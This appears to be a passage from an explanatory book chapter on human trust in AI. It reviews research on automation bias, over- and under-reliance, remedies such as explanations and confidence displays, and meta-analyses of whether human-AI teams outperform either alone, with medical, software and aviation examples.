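Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, roughly a person's expectation that someone or something will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting the drone's report. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. The pilot might distrust the drone and still accept its report because she has no time to search the slope herself. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that features of a task can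 change how much people rely on an AI without changing how much they say they trust it, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for recording what people do.

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a machine's abilities, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. They also consider how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability (resolution) and whether it attaches to a particular function or moment (specificity). If the drone's reports are right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 65 per cent in fog, a pilot who gives every report an 80 per cent chance of being right trusts it too little in clear weather and too much in fog.

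*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names the behaviour that can follow from too much or too little trust. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the rejection of automation that would have helped. Lee and See report that some paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers or managers automate a job without enough thought for the people who have to work with the result.

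### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

In a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave some participants a computer that monitored the instruments and made recommendations. The computer was highly but not perfectly reliable. These participants did worse at monitoring than participants who had no computer. They missed events that the computer failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments in front of them showed something else.

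The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 after drifting off course for about a day without the crew noticing. Its satellite antenna had come loose, and the navigation system had switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. One officer didn't see a buoy the ship should have passed, but reported passing it because the display showed the ship on its route.

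### When does reviewing an AI's answers help?

Suppose an AI chooses between two options, such as "fault" and "no fault", and is right in 80 of 100 cases. A reviewer follows it in 12 of the 20 cases it gets wrong, which is over-reliance, and rejects its answer in eight of the 80 it gets right, which is under-reliance. The team gets 72 cases right by following correct answers and eight by rejecting wrong ones. Its total of 80 is the same as the AI's alone, so her review did not improve accuracy. If she followed only ten of the wrong answers, the team would get 82 right.

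Review helps only if the reviewer rejects more wrong answers than right ones, and that becomes harder as the AI improves. The table assumes that the reviewer still follows 60 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones as the AI improves.

| AI alone | Wrong answers she rejects | Right answers she rejects | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

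The result is worse with more than two options, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't tell her the right one. If she found the right answer only half the time after rejecting a wrong one, the team in the original example would score 76.

A better score doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Suppose the reviewer becomes more willing to follow the AI, and accepts 76 of its 80 right answers and 13 of its 20 wrong ones. The team's score rises to 83, but she catches fewer errors than before. If those errors are dangerous, the team may be worse off. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, therefore argue for separately measuring how people respond to right and wrong advice. By the same reasoning, how often experienced users let a coding agent act without approval can't show whether their trust is calibrated.

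### What people think language models know

A reviewer can reject the right cases only if she can recognise them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people recognise a language model's mistakes from what it writes. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer to each question and its explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which participants couldn't see.

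The researchers measured two gaps. One, the calibration gap, concerns how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate this error, they grouped answers by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90 per cent chance of being right, and 70 per cent of them are. She gives another 40 answers a 60 per cent chance, and half of them are right. Her error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10, or 16 percentage points.

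The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence in its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
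| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own mistakes, but very little of it reached the people reading their explanations. People's calibration was also much worse than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by being too confident.

In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. In the cases where they changed its answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right 39 per cent of the time.

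Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models are now old. The researchers also chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. People used to better results from a chatbot would have overestimated the models' accuracy.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Wrong advice also affects doctors, who know their subject much better than those participants did. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of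 the six for the other half. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These are averages over all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large.

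Because every physician had access to the AI, the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. In an experiment with nurses, Morey and colleagues also found that the AI's benefit depended heavily on whether it was right.

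Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
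|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI was misleading. These figures don't apply directly to hospitals, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and it would be unusual for an AI product to be wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But it is plausible that more experienced radiologists would do better, because they have stronger opinions of their own to weigh against the AI's output.

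### Remedies for over-reliance

#### Explanations

Designers often hope that explanations will help people notice when an AI's answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

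| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. People agreed more with wrong answers in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. Links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't guaranteed with an actual chatbot. People agreed with wrong answers in 70 per cent of cases when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent.

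Mishra and colleagues found the same one-sided effect among 240 people who judged used-car prices with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but didn't help them override wrong advice. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the car's specifications. They followed the AI more when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had set its accuracy at 75 per cent whether or not the conclusions agreed.

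Explanations helped most in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses helped much less. When the first diagnosis listed was wrong, radiologists still chose it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases.

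Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it didn't. In cases where every format was equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, though this comparison left out cases where the AI's help mattered most.

These experiments suggest that an explanation helps mainly when the reader can check it. A radiologist can compare the explanation with the scan, but someone who doesn't know the subject can judge only whether it sounds convincing.

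#### Stated confidence

An AI could instead tell people how sure it is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in the use of AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The group saw both aids together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

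*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface designs and found that displaying the AI's confidence improved reliance, but asking people to state their own confidence changed little.

Steyvers and colleagues had a more mixed result. They showed participants answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", then selected the judgements in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at recognising wrong answers, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Knowing when to doubt the model would still be useful to someone who could ask an expert.

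An AI's stated confidence helps only as far as it is accurate. A green light that signals high confidence in a wrong diagnosis gives a physician another reason to accept it. Agreement among three models can mislead in the same way, because models that learned from similar data may well make the same mistake.

#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants either decided first, waited for the advice or had to ask for it. They over-relied on the AI less with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

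In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first can therefore lead people to rely too much on their own first answer instead of on the AI. In the example of 100 cases, the reviewer would catch more of the 20 wrong answers but also reject more of the 80 right ones.

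Milder interventions ask people to reflect after seeing the AI's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a study in which people had to consider why the AI might be wrong. This reduced automation bias, but people found the task harder and more frustrating. In *Engaging with AI*, people who answered reflective questions still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

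#### An AI that criticises

The AI can also let the human make the proposal and then look for faults in it. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) recommends a similar approach, citing the computer scientist Tim Miller's suggestion that AI should give evidence for and against a person's own hypothesis instead of a recommendation.

Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in 2024. People given evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than those given recommendations, but they were slightly more prone to under-reliance. In 1999, Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues had tested a more direct critic, a program that checked blood-bank technologists' reasoning as they worked. The technologists made fewer errors identifying antibodies when they used it.

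An AI that critiques a person's plans can also raise false alarms. Suppose 80 of the person's 100 plans are good, and the AI objects to 15 of the 20 bad plans and 16 of the 80 good ones. More than half of its objections are then mistaken, and a person who accepted them all would abandon 16 good plans along with 15 bad ones. The person therefore has to judge each objection on its merits, which takes time and expertise. This method is also useless to someone who can't produce a plan.

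### When people trust the AI too little

Rejecting a good AI can do as much harm as over-relying on one, though researchers have paid more attention to over-reliance. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) let people watch an algorithm make forecasts, then choose whether to bet on it or on a human. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. In a later study, they found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

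This suggests that giving people some control over the result can reduce under-reliance. But their adjustments can also make a good forecast worse, so the designer has to decide how much adjustment to allow to get people to use the system at all.

### How misplaced trust looks in each mode

| Mode | Too much trust | Too little trust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Misses faults | Checks everything, or takes over a job the AI does well | Direct for missed faults, from experiments and accidents; some workplace reports of rejection |
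| Teammate | Defers to the AI's judgement | Ignores the AI's contribution or repeats its work | Direct for following wrong advice, but mostly from decision aids; little on under-trust |
| Limiter | Takes risks because the system should step in | Switches the system off | Indirect for risk-taking; direct for switching off related warnings |

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) measured over-trust in people supervising an automated system. Participants monitored the system for faults while doing two other tasks. They detected far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People whose only task was monitoring didn't show this effect, so supervisors' over-trust may partly reflect a choice about where to spend limited attention.

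Evidence on how readily people defer to an AI teammate is less direct, because most of it comes from decision aids. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer. Its AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient, and the paper reports a sign of over-reliance. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, all 26 participants followed a robot guide through a building when the fire alarm went off and smoke filled the corridor, although half had just seen the robot lose its way. Some may have assumed that an experiment would be safe.

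It is plausible that people take more risks when a limiter protects them, but this has been poorly tested. Lyons and colleagues' evidence of complacency about Auto GCAS comes only from a survey. The best-known behavioural evidence concerns anti-lock brakes, which help drivers keep control but don't limit them. In a 1980s study of a Munich taxi fleet, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and observers who rode as passengers judged that drivers with the brakes took more risks. The effect could be weaker for fighter pilots, because a driver feels better brakes on every trip, while a pilot may never experience an automatic recovery.

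Under-trust of a limiter is easier to observe, because people switch the limiter off. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked Hondas at dealers' service departments, it found lane departure warnings on in only about a third of the cars, but forward collision warnings on in nearly all of them. These systems warn the driver rather than override her, and some drivers probably found the lane warnings annoying rather than unreliable. Even so, many drivers kept one system on and switched off the other, so they were not simply against automation.

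## Do human–AI teams do better than the human or the AI alone?

A human–AI team achieves complementarity when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Researchers call a weaker result augmentation, in which the team does better than the human alone. A team with a good AI can still do worse than the AI alone, because the human lowers the team's results by accepting the AI's wrong answers or rejecting its right ones.

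Suppose a radiologist finds 75 of 100 tumours by herself and 80 with an AI's help, while the AI alone finds 85. The AI helps her, but the hospital would find more tumours by using the AI alone. A study that compares only her results with and without the AI wouldn't show this.

### What complementarity requires

Say Monday's pilot and her drone's image software each check the same 100 photographs for people. She gets 75 right and the software gets 80.

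| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot right | 60 | 15 |
| Pilot wrong | 20 | 5 |

Complementarity requires the human and the software to make mistakes on different photographs. In this example, at least one of them is right about 95 photographs, so the team could score up to 95. If the software had also been right about all 75 photographs the human got right, the team could never score more than 80.

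The team also has to be able to tell whose answer to use. The pilot and the software disagree on 35 photographs. If she always follows the software, the team gets 20 of those right and scores 80, the same as the software alone. To do better, she has to pick the right answer for at least 21 of the 35, whereas tossing a coin would get her 17 or 18 on average.

Choosing between answers seems to be the harder condition to meet. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that complementarity is well documented when researchers collect human and AI judgements separately and combine them statistically. So people and AI often make different mistakes. Results are much less reliable when a person sees the AI's answer and has to decide what to do with it.

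Teams that write or design something have more options, because they can combine parts of what each member produces. For some tasks, the comparison makes no sense because neither the human nor the AI could do them alone.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A positive number means the team did better.

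| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks of creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, the AI helped the human, but the team did worse than its better member would have done alone.

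The result for creative tasks is uncertain because it comes from only 34 of the 370 effects and its confidence interval includes zero. But the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so the human and the AI can each do the part they are better at. In the decision tasks, the human and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the human then chose between the two answers.

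It mattered even more who was better alone. The review illustrates this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same experimental design for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who were good at identifying birds could also recognise when the AI had misidentified one. With hotel reviews, people did little better than guessing, so on this hypothesis they had no good basis for overruling the AI. The experiments did not test the hypothesis directly.

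The human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so the averages describe that arrangement, not human–AI teams in general. The experiments also differed so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular team.

### What later reviews found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, which produces text or images. They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The intervals around the old and new results overlap, so this isn't clear evidence that complementarity has become rarer, but it is still not the norm with newer AI.

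Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence than the first. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the second figure to −0.20. AI agents did nearly all of the review, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so few of its experiments are likely to have used models from 2026.

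Teams tended to do better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers examined many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so this finding could be a coincidence. In the 2024 review, only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average result was positive but far from statistically significant.

Berger and colleagues think the experiments underestimate how well people work with AI. In the 74 papers from the 2024 review, they found that a typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions that gave people this feedback. Teams tended to do better than the better of the human or the AI alone when people got both AI explanations and feedback on their answers (g = 0.30), but did worse when people got explanations without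 feedback (g = −0.31).

The interval around the positive result runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero, and no study compared the same task with and without feedback. It is still plausible that people can't learn when to doubt an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. In many jobs, though, the right answer comes late or never. A manager who rejects an applicant on an AI's advice doesn't find out how the applicant would have done. Even a user who has learned where an AI fails may have to relearn this after an update.

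### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

Average results can hide cases in which the AI makes people perform much worse. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They did well if they were more concerned about the emergencies and less about the other patients.

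Participants worked without AI, with an AI estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both. They did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the estimates were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the estimates were most misleading. A drop of more than 100 per cent presumably means participants were more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

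Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that adding the notes to the estimates made no significant difference, even when the notes didn't support the estimate. The estimate appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo says "swept everything else away".

These nurses and this AI should have complemented each other, because the AI did poorly on cases that the nurses found easy on their own. But the nurses didn't reliably recognise when the AI's estimates were wrong, so they lost their advantage in the cases where it most needed correcting.

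Suppose accurate AI estimates improve performance by 60 per cent and misleading ones reduce it by 110 per cent, from the same starting level. If one estimate in ten is misleading, average performance rises by 43 per cent. A hospital that looked only at the average would see an improvement and miss that the AI made the assessment of one patient in ten much worse.

Morey and colleagues therefore argue that organisations should test people and AI together, and look separately at how the pair does when the AI performs well, moderately and badly. They criticise Article 14 of the EU AI Act for requiring human oversight without examining how the AI changes the overseer's judgement. Joint tests take expertise, and they are slower and more expensive than testing the AI alone. Morey and colleagues also have a stake in joint testing, since they developed a method for it.

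Most of their participants were undergraduates judging past cases, whereas a nurse on a ward could go and look at the patient. The experiment also can't show how often an AI would mislead nurses in practice. But it does measure how much harm the AI's mistakes do once a person has seen them, which a test of the AI alone can't.

### The "cybernetic teammate" at Procter & Gamble

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, first reported in 2025, produced a more encouraging result. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), 791 professionals developed new product ideas for real problems in their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist, with or without generative AI. Independent evaluators then judged the proposals.

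Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. They also reported more positive emotions. The AI helped mainly by improving the ideas people started with, and much less by helping them pick the best one.

This is strong evidence of augmentation, because the experiment was large and randomised and the best proposals went to business leaders. The experiment did not test complementarity, because none of the four groups was an AI working alone. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the AI would have written equally good proposals from the same brief or unworkable ones, and therefore how much the professionals added.

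The title also overstates how much of a teammate the AI was. It was closer to an assistant, because each professional could have finished the job without it, as the people in the other groups did. It replaced some of the benefits of a colleague for one day's work on early ideas, but the study doesn't show that it could replace a colleague in developing the product.

### METR's trial of software developers

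By contrast, a study in early 2025 by METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. METR had 16 developers do 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

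METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) published these estimates in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers who expected a lot from AI refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that he expected to take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Developers who worked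 on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit and that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19 per cent slowdown therefore applies to developers using early-2025 tools on familiar code, and doesn't establish how AI affects coding now.

The gap between how fast the developers were and how fast they felt is still a good reason to doubt self-reports. In its May survey on the effects of AI tools, METR (2026) called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. It considered them flawed mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

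Both experiments compared developers with and without AI, but neither tested an agent working alone. Testing agents alone matters more now than in early 2025, because they can do far more of a programming task without help.

### When the human alone gets worse

All these comparisons treat the human's own ability as fixed. But if people lose skills while working with AI, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators, the human alone becomes easier to outperform.

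A 2025 study of colonoscopies is the best-known evidence of this. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to help doctors detect growths. Doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in unassisted examinations during the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

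The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The difference was six percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a difference remained after adjustment for other factors.

The study does not prove that the AI caused the drop. It did not assign doctors or patients at random, and it had no comparison group of centres that never got the AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, for example if doctors preferred to use the AI on patients who seemed more likely to have them. Other changes over those months could also have contributed.

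Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to a machine pointing out growths might look less carefully when it is off, and recover within days once she knows it will stay off. Lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Three months of records can't show which happened.

Such a decline would also distort how hospitals judge their AI. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30 per cent of patients with AI, and their unaided rate falls from 28 per cent to 22. The AI's apparent benefit grows from two percentage points to eight, though doctors using it find no more adenomas than before. A hospital can avoid this by recording its doctors' unaided rate before it introduces the AI and comparing later results with that rate.

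### Is one mode better than the others?

None of these studies compares supervisor, teammate and limiter modes on the same task, and most are about decision aids. Hughes and Habli point out that even teams that look alike may be doing different work. In one simulated disaster, the team members carry out the rescues themselves, while in another they only decide where to send rescuers.

Some separate evidence exists for the teammate and limiter modes. In McNeese and colleagues' emergency game, mixed teams did better than all-human teams but worse than all-AI teams, so adding AI helped, but there was no complementarity.

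Cars with automatic emergency braking crash less than cars without it, so a limiter can also help the human. Comparing the team with the limiter alone makes little sense, because an emergency brake can't drive a car. The driver and the brake do better together than either could alone, but the same is true of a driver and an ordinary brake.

An advantage of limiters such as automatic brakes is that the driver doesn't have to judge whose answer to use, because the designer has already decided when the brake overrides her. This works as long as the designer chose the right conditions and the sensors are accurate.

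De Winter's estimates for steering around a pedestrian come closest to a direct comparison. He expected fewer collisions if the automation steered alone than if it shared control with the driver. However, his estimates cover one manoeuvre lasting a few seconds, and he had to assume how often the automation would be right.

A proper comparison of the three modes would use the same simulated task and the same AI in each, and would also test the human and the AI separately. It would have to include cases where the AI performs badly, or it would favor the mode that gives the AI the most control. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a well-designed version of one mode might outperform a poorly designed version of another.

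### Does a human check make a good AI worse?

When an AI is much better at a task than the person checking it, that person's corrections may do more harm than good. In the 2024 review, teams performed much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, and letting people overrule the AI on a hotel-review task lowered accuracy by four percentage points. By this argument, a hospital with an excellent diagnostic AI should stop letting doctors overrule it, and the same will apply to more jobs as AI improves.

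The usual reply is that average accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI gets 980 of 1,000 cases right, and two of its 20 mistakes would be fatal. A doctor overrules it 39 times, correcting ten mistakes and changing 29 right answers to wrong ones. Assume that all the mistakes she adds are minor, and that a fatal mistake is as bad as 100 minor ones.

| | Minor mistakes | Fatal mistakes | Total harm |
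|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 18 | 2 | 218 |
| Doctor checks and catches both fatal mistakes | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Doctor checks and misses both | 37 | 2 | 237 |

Her checking lowers accuracy from 98 to 96.1 per cent whether or not she catches the fatal mistakes. Catching them would clearly justify that loss, but otherwise the hospital would have done better without her checking.

So the reply depends on whether people catch the worst mistakes. Some are easy to spot, such as a dose a hundred times too high. But Morey and colleagues' participants followed misleading estimates in cases they would have judged correctly alone, and people are generally bad at noticing rare events. A hospital that keeps a human check to catch rare, disastrous mistakes needs to test whether its doctors catch them.

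Another argument for keeping a human involved is that somebody has to be accountable for the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that helping the human can be the right goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A harmed patient needs someone who can explain what happened and put it right, and accuracy figures don't measure whether there is such a person.

But there is little evidence about how well this works. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that can act with some independence, found no study of accountability or redress after an AI error. Putting a person in charge can also give an organisation someone to blame, if that person has no realistic chance of catching the mistake.

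A doctor can be accountable without reviewing every answer. She could be responsible for how her department uses the AI, check a sample of its decisions, and decide the kinds of cases it handles badly herself. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the AI only the parts of a decision task that it is clearly better at. The hospital would first have to find out which parts those are, and test again whenever the AI changes.
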